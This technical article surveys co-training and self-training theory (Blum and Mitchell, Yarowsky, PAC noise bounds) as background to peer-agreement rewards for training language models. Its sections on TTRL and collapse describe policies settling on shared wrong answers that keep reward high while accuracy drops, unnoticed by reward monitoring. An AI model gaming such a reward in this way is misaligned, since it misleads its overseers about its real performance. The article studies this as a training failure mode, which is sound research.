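# Co-training and tri-training as precursors of peer-agreement rewards for language models

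## Learning from unlabelled examples, and rewards without an answer key

Co-training is a machine learning technique in which two learners label examples for each other. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced it in 1998 for problems where a few examples come with the right answer and many more don't. Zhi-Hua Zhou and Ming Li published tri-training in 2005. It uses three learners, and when two agree on an example's label, the third learns from it. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models in a similar way, rewarding a model when its answer to a question matches another model's answer, or its own answer to a reworded version of the question. This reward needs no human labelling, but a wrong answer also earns it whenever both sides agree. The classical algorithms came with proofs that they work under certain assumptions about the data.

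### Self-training and its errors

A classifier is a rule that assigns each example to a class, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan applicant. A program usually learns such a rule from labelled data, which are examples given with their true class. Labels cost money because somebody has to read the emails, and some can never be obtained. A lender, for example, does not find out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Unlabelled examples are cheap, and *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical case as one where they far outnumber the labelled ones. Using them avoids wasting data, but does not always improve the classifier. *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (Chawla and Karakoulas, 2005) cites an analysis by Cozman and colleagues in which unlabelled data made a classifier worse because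 the model's assumptions were wrong.

Self-training is one of the earliest ways to use unlabelled data. A program trains a classifier on the labelled examples and runs it on the unlabelled ones. When the classifier's confidence in a prediction passes a threshold, the program keeps the prediction as a pseudo-label, which it treats as correct, and adds the example to the training set. It then retrains the classifier and repeats the process until no more predictions pass the threshold. Amini and colleagues note that if the program pseudo-labels everything in the first round, the next classifier performs just like the first. A very strict threshold also has a weakness, because it relies on a confidence estimate that comes from a small sample.

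Suppose a spam filter starts with a handful of labelled emails, and the only two that contain the word "invoice" both happen to be spam. The filter estimates how likely an email with that word is to be spam by counting, with one imaginary email added to each class so that no estimate reaches 0 or 1. This gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%. Suppose also that the filter labels an email as spam when the estimate is above 70%. Of the 40 unlabelled emails that contain "invoice", 30 are legitimate bills, but the filter labels all 40 as spam and adds them to its training set. Its estimate rises to (42 + 1)/(42 + 2), or about 98%, although nobody has checked any of the new labels. Legitimate bills also tend to share other words, such as "attached", so the filter now treats those as signs of spam too and extends the mistake to emails that don't mention invoices.

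This is usually called confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling left an error of 11.4%. Blending pairs of images and their labels during training, which makes a network's predictions less confident, reduced the error to 7.2%. With only 500 labelled images, blending left an error of 32.1%, and they then required every training batch to contain a minimum number of images with true labels. A method that has no true labels cannot meet that requirement.

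### What a proof about learning promises

Learning theory has a standard notion of success, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A PAC learner must reach a low error with high probability, from a feasible number of examples and in feasible computing time. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, explain the idea with a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During training the official searches every traveller, so each example comes with its true label. The official accepts a rule that errs on at most 20% of travellers (the tolerance, ε = 0.2) and wants to be 98% sure of getting one (a failure chance of δ = 0.02). If the official chooses among N candidate rules, one of which is perfect, then

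m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

random travellers are enough, and any rule that fits all of them will do. The proof takes a few lines. A rule with an error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m of them in a row with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For the m above, this equals δ/N. There are fewer than N bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below δ. A thousand candidate rules call for 55 travellers and a million for 89.

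Now let the searches go wrong from time to time. In the classification noise model of Angluin and Laird, each label flips with some probability η below one half, independently of all the others. (A wider version, which matters for co-training, lets each true class have its own rate.) Perhaps no rule fits every example any more, so the learner picks the one with the fewest disagreements. A rule with true error d disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate η + d(1 − 2η). If η is 0.3, the perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule with an error of 20% disagrees with 38%, and a large enough sample tells the two apart. The bound on the sample size becomes

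m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

or about 3,600 travellers for the thousand rules that needed 55 before. As η approaches one half the gap closes. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, gives the reason: at exactly one half every label is a fair coin toss, and no amount of computation can extract anything from it.

So a learner can tolerate many wrong labels, provided that the errors are random. Angluin and Laird report a result of Kearns and Li that if an adversary may choose which examples to corrupt and how, then for a very wide range of problems no learner can succeed once the share of corrupted examples reaches ε. No adversary chose the spam filter's pseudo-labels, but their errors aren't random either. All 30 honest bills were mislabelled for the same reason. The rule "invoice means spam" agrees with all of those labels, so counting disagreements will never expose it.

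### Rewards for reasoning models

A language model that works on a maths problem writes out some reasoning and then a final answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one response sampled from it, including the reasoning. A program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It doesn't score the reasoning. Training then makes rollouts like those that received a reward of 1 more probable.

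"Well" needs a standard of comparison. The older method of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without that network. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the standard. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

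Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives this same number. The update pushes up the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and pushes down the others. A clipping rule limits the size of the step, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model.

If one rollout in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a right rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are right.

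If all four rollouts are right, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All advantages are then zero, and the reward has no effect on the policy. The same happens when all four are wrong. This is common enough that *DAPO* (2025), a system for this kind of training, samples more questions than it needs and discards those on which the rollouts are all right or all wrong.

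### The model's own vote as the answer key

GRPO only needs a rule that assigns rewards of 1 or 0, and the rule need not involve a known answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaces the answer key with a vote among the policy's own answers. The policy answers a question 64 times, and the most frequent final answer, the majority answer, becomes the pseudo-label. A GRPO update then uses 32 of the rollouts with a self-agreement reward, which is 1 if a rollout matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. The method is called "test-time" because the team trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same questions.

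Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Zuo and colleagues distinguish TTRL from traditional self-training, which works offline. TTRL takes a new vote at every step, so the labels can improve along with the policy. They regard the accuracy of the initial model's majority vote as the ceiling for older methods, and in one run on AMC, another set of competition problems, the average accuracy of a smaller model ended more than 20 points above that ceiling. The labels still come from the learner, though, so when the majority is wrong, wrong answers are rewarded. If the true answer is 12 and four rollouts end in 12, 15, 15 and 15, an answer key gives the right rollout an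 advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Using the majority answer as the key reverses every sign, so the right rollout gets −1.73 and the others +0.58 each.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive how this plays out over many updates. They look at a single question, lump all wrong answers together and leave out clipping and the penalty. Let p be the probability that a rollout is right. For groups of three, their formula reduces to a rate of change in p proportional to

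p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The same holds for larger odd groups. A group with a given number of right answers and a group with the same number of wrong answers change the policy by equal amounts in opposite directions, and p determines which of the two is more common. Training on the vote therefore reinforces whichever answer the policy already gives more often. This simplified model is pessimistic in one respect, because real wrong answers differ from one another, so the right answer can win a vote with far less than half of the rollouts.

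Zuo and colleagues use this scatter to explain why TTRL works on hard questions. At the start of their run on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of the base model's predictions, so a wrong rollout usually differed from a wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0, an effect they call a "Lucky Hit". This explanation is weaker than it looks, because rewards can be mostly correct and still reinforce a wrong answer. If ten rollouts are all wrong and two of them share the majority answer, eight of the ten rewards are correct, but GRPO assigns +2 to the two that match and −0.5 to the rest, so the only answer it reinforces is wrong. The improvement presumably comes from questions on which the majority answer is right, and from whatever the policy learns there that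 carries over to other questions.

Wrong answers can also agree with one another. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex reasoning tasks the majority may reflect a systematic bias. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a false but popular answer then earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote from round to round, much as the word "invoice" reinforced the spam filter's mistake.

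### Collapse

In the worst case, training collapses, meaning that the reward stays high or rises while accuracy or the variety of answers falls sharply. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute collapse to the policy producing its own reward from a single view of the question. Agreement is easier to reach than correctness, so a policy can settle on a wrong answer that nearly all rollouts share. A policy that answered "0" to every question would receive the full reward every time. Methods that reward a model's confidence instead of its agreement have a similar weakness, because repetitive text can score very well.

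Once the policy has collapsed onto a shared wrong answer, GRPO does little to correct it. When all rollouts on a question agree, their rewards are identical and their advantages are zero, so the reward no longer moves the policy away from the error. Only the penalty for diverging from the reference model and training on other questions can still do so. The reward also stays high, so monitoring it alone won't reveal the collapse. Experiments are needed to determine how often collapse occurs in practice and how much a second model helps prevent it.

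*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal framework for when self-generated labels are reliable. For labels that come from another learner, there has been some theory since 1998. A second spam filter that looked only at the sender's address would also make mistakes, but those mistakes would not be especially likely on emails with the word "invoice". They might therefore be effectively random for the first filter, which can still learn from labels with random errors. Peer-agreement rewards similarly replace a language model's own vote with another model's answer. What can be proved about learning from another learner's labels, and do the assumptions behind the proofs hold when both learners are language models?

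## Co-training: two classifiers that label web pages for each other

The idea behind co-training was in use three years before it had a theory. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (David Yarowsky, 1995) describes a program that works out which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intended. It starts from almost no labelled text and labels the rest itself.

"Plant", for example, can mean a living thing or a factory. The program relies on two regularities of English. Nearby words usually show which meaning is intended, as in "plant life" or "assembly plant". And a writer who uses the word several times in one document nearly always means the same thing by it. Yarowsky checked the second regularity on ten words, using 37,232 hand-labelled examples. When a word occurred more than once in a document, it had the document's majority meaning 99.8% of the time.

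The run on "plant" began with 7,538 unlabelled occurrences and one seed word for each meaning, "life" and "manufacturing". The program labelled the 82 occurrences with "life" nearby as living plants and the 106 with "manufacturing" nearby as factories, which left 98% without a label. From the labelled occurrences it learned a ranked list of further clues, such as "animal" or "equipment" a few words away. It then classified each occurrence by its highest-ranked clue and kept the labels whose probability passed a threshold. If several occurrences in a document had the same label, the program could extend it to the others there. In one document, it extended the label from two mentions of living plants to a phrase about "plant egg cells", which allowed it to learn "cell" as a new clue. It repeated these steps until the labels stopped changing. Unlike the spam filter, it also removed labels that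 later rounds made doubtful.

The program averaged 96.5% accuracy over twelve ambiguous words when its seed words came from dictionary definitions. The same kind of classifier reached 96.1% when trained on hand-labelled text without the document rule, and always guessing the more common meaning gives 63.9%. The choice of seeds could greatly affect accuracy. With only two seed words, the program was right on 59.6% of the occurrences of "sake" (benefit or drink), compared with 82.8% for always guessing the more common meaning. Seeds from a dictionary raised its accuracy to 95.8%.

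Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, interpret Yarowsky's method as a case of co-training. Each occurrence of "plant" has two descriptions, the document it appears in and the words around it, and labels pass from one to the other. This interpretation fits the document rule well, but the rule explains only part of the method's success. Without it, the dictionary-seeded program still averaged 94.8%. Yarowsky attributes this to the redundancy of language. An occurrence tends to have several clues around it, so a program that has learned one clue can learn another.

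### Sufficient and compatible views

Blum and Mitchell wanted to classify web pages. Their first view of a page is the text on it, and their second is the text of the links that point to it from other pages. They write an example as a pair x = (x₁, x₂), with one part for each view, and assume that there is a perfect rule for each. If f₁ is the perfect rule for page text and f₂ the perfect rule for link text, then

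f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = the true label

for every example that can occur. This makes each view sufficient: with enough labelled data, a learner could classify pages from that view alone. It also makes the two rules compatible with the data, which means that they never contradict each other on a real example.

Compatibility is useful because a program can check it without labels. Take the pair of rules "course pages contain the word 'syllabus'" and "links to course pages contain the word 'course'". If a page contains "syllabus" but its only incoming link reads "my notes", at least one of the rules is wrong, whatever the page's true class. A large unlabelled collection can eliminate many candidate pairs in this way, so fewer labels are needed to choose among the rest. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2006) uses the same observation in a different method, which finds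 the pages on which the two views' classifiers disagree and asks a person to label one of them.

Agreement alone can't identify the right pair of rules, however. Two rules that call every page a course page always agree, and so do two perfect rules with all their answers reversed. Co-training relies on the small labelled set to favour the correct pair. The views also have to differ. Blum and Mitchell mention the extreme case in which both views of every example are identical. Any rule then agrees with its own copy, so the unlabelled examples may provide no information.

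Blum and Mitchell concede that perfect compatibility is an oversimplification. Some link texts, such as "click here", lead to pages of every kind, so no rule that looks only at the link can label all of those pages correctly. They define the degree of compatibility as one minus the probability that the two rules contradict each other on a random example, but assume throughout that it equals 1.

### The algorithm

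Co-training starts with a small labelled set L and a large unlabelled set U. The user chooses four numbers, u, p, n and k. The program then works as follows.

1. Draw u examples at random from U to form a pool.
2. Train a classifier h₁ on L, using only the first view.
3. Train a classifier h₂ on L, using only the second view.
4. Let h₁ pick from the pool the p examples that it most confidently rates positive and the n that it most confidently rates negative.
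5. Let h₂ do the same.
6. Add all of these examples to L, each with the label from the classifier that picked it.
7. Refill the pool with 2p + 2n random examples from U, and go back to step 2 until k rounds are complete.

Suppose h₂ has learned that links containing "course" usually lead to course pages. It picks a page that such a link points to and labels it positive. In the next round, h₁ trains on the text of that page, which may contain words like "handouts" that none of the original labelled pages had. Self-training on page text is less likely to add such a page, because a text classifier is most confident about pages that resemble the ones it trained on.

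The same exchange could correct the spam filter that treated "invoice" as a sign of spam. From two labelled examples, it estimated a 75% chance that an email containing the word was spam. If a second filter recognises the addresses of known suppliers and labels ten of their invoices as legitimate, the estimate falls to (2 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 21%. This works only if the address filter correctly labels emails that the text filter gets wrong.

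Fixing p and n keeps the classes in proportion. A filter with a confidence threshold could label all 40 "invoice" emails as spam at once, whereas a quota of one spam and three legitimate emails per round would prevent that. But the user must know roughly how common each class is to set the quota, and the classifier must label that many emails every round, however unsure it is.

Blum and Mitchell first let the classifiers pick from all of U, but got better results with the smaller pool. They presume that a small pool forces the classifiers to pick more representative examples. With hundreds of pages to choose from, a classifier could keep picking near-copies of the pages that are easiest to classify.

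In step 6, all the new labels go into one shared set, and both classifiers retrain on it. Half of the pseudo-labels that h₁ learns from can be its own, so the original algorithm still contains a good deal of self-training. A confident mistake by h₁ enters the next training set of both classifiers. Some later versions keep the labels separate. Goldman and Zhou designed one in 2000 for learners without separate views, and Chawla and Karakoulas later tested it. In that version, each classifier labels examples only for the other.

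### The experiment on university web pages

Blum and Mitchell tested the algorithm on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. The task was to recognise course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. They set aside 263 random pages for testing and used 12 others as labelled training data, three of them course home pages and nine not. The remaining 776 served as unlabelled data. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier picked one positive and three negative pages from a pool of 75, so the training set gained up to 240 pseudo-labelled pages. Blum and Mitchell repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data and averaged the results.

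Both classifiers used naive Bayes, which estimates how often each word occurs in each class. It multiplies the estimates for all the words on a page, as if the words occurred independently within a class. A combined classifier multiplied the probabilities from the two views. If the text classifier gives a 60% probability that a page is a course page and the link classifier gives 90%, the products are 0.54 for "course" and 0.04 for "other", which rescale to 93% and 7%.

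| Error on the test pages | Page text | Link text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the 12 labelled pages | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

A program that always answers "not a course page" is wrong 22% of the time. The combined classifier's mistakes fell from about 29 per test set to about 13, a large gain for twelve labels. The link-text classifier improved by roughly two pages out of 263, and an average over five splits of the same collection is weak evidence for a difference that small. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links may contain too few words to express a good rule. If so, the link view wasn't sufficient, and the page classifier improved despite being paired with a rather weak classifier.

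The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having two views. The classifiers in the top row learned from 12 pages and ignored the unlabelled ones, so the comparison supports the claim that unlabelled pages helped. A fairer baseline for co-training would have been a single classifier that labelled the same unlabelled pages and learned from its own labels. Blum and Mitchell note that they had only one dataset and one target, and that further experiments would be needed to find out exactly what produced the pattern.

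### How far one label can travel

To explain why so few labels might be enough, Blum and Mitchell draw the data as a graph. Each possible value of the first view is a dot on the left, and each possible value of the second view is a dot on the right. Each example is a line joining its two dots. The graph is bipartite because lines run only from one side to the other. In a small version, the first view could be just a page's heading and the second the wording of one link.

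| Example | Heading on the page | Wording of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Syllabus | CS 101 |
| 2 | Syllabus | course page |
| 3 | Handouts | course page |
| 4 | Publications | my advisor |
| 5 | Publications | home page |
| 6 | Curriculum vitae | home page |

The drawing has four dots on each side and six lines. Examples 1 to 3 are connected, as are examples 4 to 6, but no line joins the two groups. Each group is called a connected component. Suppose somebody labels example 1 as a course page. The heading is a sufficient view, so any page with the heading "Syllabus" must be a course page, including example 2. Example 2 has the link "course page", so any page with that link wording must also be a course page, including example 3. One label has therefore determined the class of three examples. A learner that used only the headings could not have labeled example 3.

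This argument gives a formula for a learner that memorises what it can deduce and otherwise answers "I don't know". Let Pⱼ be the share of all examples that fall in component j. If m random examples have labels, the chance that the class of the next example remains unknown is

Σⱼ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)ᵐ.

If the six kinds of page above are equally common, each of the two components contains half the pages. After labeling two pages chosen at random, there is a 25% chance that the next page is still undecided, and after labeling five, the chance is 3%. For a learner that uses only the headings, each heading is a separate component, so the chances are 53% and 22%.

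The formula assumes that the learner has already seen every kind of page. Until then, each new unlabelled page adds a line to the drawing, and some of those lines merge two components into one, which reduces the number of labels the learner needs. Blum and Mitchell work out a simple case with N possible contents in each view, half of them in each class, where every combination within a class is equally likely. There are N²/2 combinations, but on the order of N log N unlabelled examples are enough to leave just two components. For N = 1,000, that is roughly 7,000 examples, compared with 500,000 combinations. The learner has to see each dot at least once, and by then the lines have usually connected everything that can be connected.

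In real data, two halves of a component may be joined only by a rare kind of page. If one page in 10,000 is of that kind, the learner will need about 10,000 unlabelled pages on average to find the connection. Later theory addresses such bottlenecks with a condition called expansion.

Labels can also spread to the wrong pages. If we add a seventh page to the drawing, a course page with the heading "Handouts" and the link "home page", its line joins the two components. The label from example 1 then spreads to "home page", "Curriculum vitae" and "Publications", and the learner labels every page a course page. The error comes from a single ambiguous link, which breaks the assumption that link text is sufficient to classify a page. A learner whose only label is on example 1 cannot detect this error.

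Yarowsky's data have a similar flaw. The document rule holds 99.8% of the time, but in a large enough graph the few exceptions can join the two meanings of "plant". Yarowsky avoided this by treating the rule as strong evidence that other clues could override. About half of the occurrences in those data were also alone in their document, so they had no other occurrence to share a label with.

Strict deduction would do little for full web pages, because hardly any two have exactly the same text, so most components would consist of a single page. Blum and Mitchell suggest considering a few attributes of each page instead of all its words. Another solution is naive Bayes, which lets pages with similar words influence one another. Labels can then spread between pages that share no exact view, but each step becomes a guess. For this setting, Blum and Mitchell proved a theorem that requires the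 two views to be independent once the class is known.

### Natural views and random ones

Web pages have two natural views, and Blum and Mitchell expected other data to have them too. For example, a program that looks for the American president in television broadcasts could start with a recogniser for front views of his face. The segments it finds would supply recordings of his voice to train a second recogniser, which could then find segments where he is facing away from the camera. But many datasets have a single list of features with no natural split.

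Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, compared algorithms that use a split between views with algorithms that ignore it. On data with a natural split into independent views, the algorithms that used the split did better. Both kinds learned from labelled and unlabelled text, so this result is more direct evidence than the web page experiment that the second view itself helps.

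They also found that co-training can outperform algorithms without a split even when the two views are artificial. Muslea and colleagues describe creating such views by dividing the vocabulary of a text collection into two arbitrary halves. This result is surprising because there is no second source of information. The redundancy that Yarowsky relied on probably explains it. Nigam (2001), in *Using Unlabeled Data to Improve Text Classification*, gives the example of a classifier that has learned to associate "homework" with course pages. The word "lecture" is also common in the unlabelled pages that contain "homework", so the classifier learns to associate it with course pages too. If a random split puts "homework" in one half of the vocabulary and "lecture" in the other, the classifier for the first half can label pages that the classifier for the second half learns from.

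The two halves are unlikely to be independent, though. Pages for courses with weekly assignments tend to contain both "homework" and "due", while pages for research seminars may contain neither. So even among course pages, a word in one half helps predict the words in the other. Co-training can evidently help under some dependence, although the gain is less dependable than with natural views. Muslea and colleagues think that arbitrary splits suit text because it has so many features, and doubt that such splits would work for most other problems. Chawla and Karakoulas, citing Nigam and Ghani, warn that performance can deteriorate when there is no realistic split into independent and sufficient views.

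Ng and Cardie, in *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, tested the methods on a language-processing task without a natural split. Self-training did better than co-training, as did a variant of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the classifier to them. Self-training was also less sensitive than co-training to changes in its settings. Adding a second classifier can therefore make results worse if its view is a poor one. This is hard to detect beforehand from the labelled data. Three labelled course pages, the number used in the 1998 experiment, are too few to measure whether two halves of a vocabulary are independent among course pages.

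## What conditional independence guarantees

Two views of a web page are conditionally independent given the label if, once we know whether it is a course page, its text gives no further help in guessing the wording of the links to it. Blum and Mitchell write the condition as

Pr[x₁ = a | x₂ = b] = Pr[x₁ = a | f₂(x₂) = f₂(b)]

for every pair (a, b) that can occur, and require the same with the views swapped. The left side is the probability of text a among pages with link wording b. The right side is its probability among all pages of the same class. If 30% of course pages have the heading "Syllabus", the share must be 30% among course pages with the link "CS 101" and also 30% among those with the link "course page". Across the whole collection the views still depend on each other, because a "Syllabus" heading makes a course page more likely and so makes "CS 101" more likely too.

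Conditional independence seems plausible at first for web pages, since one person writes the page and somebody else writes the link. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) describes artificial data in which it holds exactly. A random grammar generates sentences with slots of various types, such as noun phrases, and fills each slot based only on its type, so a phrase and its context are independent given the type. Real text follows this pattern only roughly. "Paris" and "Mount Everest" are both places, but a sentence about climbing is much more likely to contain "Mount Everest".

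### The theorem and its premises

Blum and Mitchell's Theorem 1 concerns a learner that has a class of candidate rules for each view, with a perfect rule in each. It has three premises:

1. The views are conditionally independent given the label.
2. The class of rules for the second view is PAC-learnable with classification noise.
3. The learner has a weakly useful predictor h for the first view.

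Under these premises, the learner can reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled examples alone.

Many classes of rules satisfy the second premise, including every class that an algorithm can learn from estimated frequencies, such as how often a word occurs in positive examples, without seeing individual examples.

The initial weak predictor has to satisfy two inequalities, for some ε that isn't vanishingly small:

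Pr[h = 1] ≥ ε and Pr[f = 1 | h = 1] ≥ Pr[f = 1] + ε,

where f is the true label. Take the rule that calls a page a course page if it contains the word "handouts". Suppose 22% of all pages are course pages, 10% of all pages contain the word, and half of those are course pages. The word raises the probability of a course page from 22% to 50%, so the rule qualifies with ε = 0.1. Yet it is wrong on 22% of pages, because it accepts 5% wrongly and misses 17%. A rule that always answers "not a course page" has the same error but doesn't qualify, since it never gives a positive answer. When one class is rare, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a predictor can start the process.

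### The proof

The predictor h reads the text of each unlabelled page and assigns a label. A second learner receives only these labels and the pages' links. The proof shows that, for this learner, the errors in the labels are ordinary classification noise.

Let p be the share of pages that are truly positive, c the share that h labels positive, and q the share of those positive labels that are correct. Bayes' rule gives

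Pr[h = 1 | f = 1] = qc/p and Pr[h = 1 | f = 0] = (1 − q)c/(1 − p).

So h mislabels positive examples at rate α = 1 − qc/p and negative examples at rate β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p).

Since h uses only the text, and the text is independent of the links within each class, h's mistakes are also independent of the links within each class. A course page with the link "CS 101" has the same chance α of a wrong label as a course page with the link "my lecture notes". The second learner's training labels are therefore equivalent to true labels that have each been flipped at random, with one probability for positives and another for negatives.

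The two rates add up to

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

Both c and q − p are at least ε by the definition of a weakly useful predictor, and p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so the two noise rates sum to at most 1 − 4ε², which is below 1. Blum and Mitchell complete the proof with a lemma showing that a class that is learnable when the two noise rates are equal is also learnable when they differ, provided they sum to less than 1, even if one of them exceeds one half.

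Suppose half of all pages are course pages, h labels half of all pages positive, and 60% of those labels are correct, so p = 0.5, c = 0.5 and q = 0.6. Then

α = 1 − (0.6 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4 and β = (0.4 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4.

The sum is 0.8, so the theorem applies, although h is right only 60% of the time. With a thousand candidate rules for the links and a 2% chance of failure, Angluin and Laird's formula for noisy labels gives about 14,400 examples for an error of 20% and about 230,000 for an error of 5%. Those are large numbers for such a simple task, but nobody has to label the examples.

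The "handouts" rule shows why the lemma is necessary. It misses 77% of course pages and wrongly accepts 6% of other pages, so α = 0.77 and β = 0.06. The learner can make these rates equal by adding noise to the labels. If it changes each negative label to positive with a probability of 41%, both rates become 45%, and it can then use a standard algorithm for noisy labels. The learner usually doesn't know α and β, so it tries many flipping probabilities and compares the resulting rules on a separate set of examples labelled by h.

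In a longer version of the paper, Blum and Mitchell warn that this comparison can go wrong. A perfect rule disagrees with 22% of the "handouts" labels, whereas a rule that always answers "not a course page" disagrees with only 10%, so a learner that only counts disagreements would choose the useless constant rule. The proof instead adds how often a rule answers "yes" among pages labelled negative to how often it answers "no" among pages labelled positive. The perfect rule then scores 0.19 + 0.50 = 0.69, which is lower, and therefore better, than the constant rule's 0 + 1 = 1. In the experiment on university pages, fixing the numbers of positive and negative picks served a similar purpose, and Blum and Mitchell found the results sensitive to those numbers.

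The longer version also drops the requirement that the perfect rules for the two views never contradict each other. Contradictions add noise, as long as the views are otherwise independent and the rules agree more often than chance. In the example with two noise rates of 40%, if the rules for text and links contradict each other on 10% of pages, half in each direction, the noise rates rise to only 42%.

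The theorem establishes that another view's labels can be worth learning from even when a large share of them is wrong. It is less informative about the co-training algorithm. In the proof, h labels random pages once and only the other learner trains on them, whereas the algorithm retrains both classifiers for many rounds on their most confident labels. Dasgupta and colleagues see no apparent relationship between the two procedures.

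### When the mistakes depend on the second view

Suppose the error rates stay at 40% but independence no longer holds. Out of 1,000 pages, 500 are course pages, and h mislabels 200 pages of each class. The 200 that it wrongly accepts are all research seminars with the link "seminar", and the 200 that it misses are all laboratory courses with the link "lab".

The second learner receives a positive label with every "seminar" link and a negative one with every "lab" link. A rule that treats "seminar" as a sign of a course page and "lab" as a sign of something else agrees with all 1,000 labels, while the true rule disagrees with 400 of them. Any learner that tries to fit its labels will therefore choose the wrong rule and have the same 40% error as h, and more pages of the same kind will not correct it. If the mistakes had been independent of the links, 40% of the labels would have been wrong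 for each kind of page, so the right label would have been in the majority for every kind.

The values of p, c, q, α and β are the same in both cases, so measuring how often h is wrong, even within each class, can't distinguish them. The cases differ in which pages h gets wrong, and finding that out requires true labels for pages with each kind of link.

If the two views are identical, the second learner can fit the labels perfectly by copying h, the classifier that produced them. Wang and Zhou (2017) note in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* that co-training degenerates into self-training when the classifiers don't disagree.

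### Four pairs of rules that always agree

Blum and Mitchell note another consequence of conditional independence in a footnote. In the graph of page headings and link wordings, it connects every heading that occurs on course pages to every link wording that leads to course pages. If some pair never occurred together, knowing the heading would give information about the link beyond the class. (The six pages in the earlier table don't meet this condition, since "Handouts" never occurred with "CS 101".) The same holds for non-course pages, so the graph has exactly two connected components, one for each class.

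Two rules that never contradict each other must give the same answer throughout a component. With two components and two possible answers, that leaves four pairs of rules:

- the true rules,
- the true rules with every answer reversed,
- two rules that always answer "yes",
- two rules that always answer "no".

Agreement alone can't distinguish between the four, so the result depends on the initial predictor. With balanced classes, a predictor that is right 60% of the time disagrees with 40% of the true labels and 60% of the reversed ones, so the learner moves towards the truth. A predictor that is right 40% of the time is closer to the reversed labels, so with the same unlabelled pages the learner moves towards the reversed rules and ends up wrong almost everywhere. The two views agree almost perfectly in both cases.

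Balcan and Blum's *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* extends the argument to rules that agree almost always. In the simplest version, both views are texts of the same kind and one rule classifies both. Suppose the rule answers "yes" to a share s of the texts from negative examples. The two texts of a negative example are independent draws, so the rule gives them different answers with probability 2s(1 − s). This is small only if s is close to 0 or 1. The same holds for positive examples, which again leaves four possibilities. If the classes are equally common and the rule gives different answers on 2% of examples, it must be within about 2% of the true rule, the reversed rule or one of the constants.

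A program can recognise the constants without labels, because they give the same answer everywhere. With enough unlabelled examples, a single labelled one can then be enough to choose between the true rule and its reverse. For linear separators, which divide the examples with a flat boundary, Balcan and Blum's algorithm doesn't need a good initial predictor. It draws many random boundaries, some of which will be weakly useful by chance, and uses each one as h in Blum and Mitchell's procedure. Among the results that aren't nearly constant, it keeps the one with the least disagreement between views, then uses the labelled example to decide whether to reverse it.

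Conditional independence reduces the need for labels even when there are no unlabelled examples. According to *Supervised Learning and Co-training*, by Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, an ordinary PAC learner needs about d/ε labelled examples, where ε is the tolerated error and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of rules is. If two views with dimensions d₁ and d₂ are conditionally independent, about √(d₁d₂/ε) are enough. For dimensions of 10 and an error of 1%, this means 1,000 labelled examples in the ordinary case and 100 with independent views, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding unlabelled data reduces the 100 labelled examples to one. Darnstädt and colleagues find this last result impressive but call the underlying assumptions "somewhat idealized" and unlikely to hold strictly in practice.

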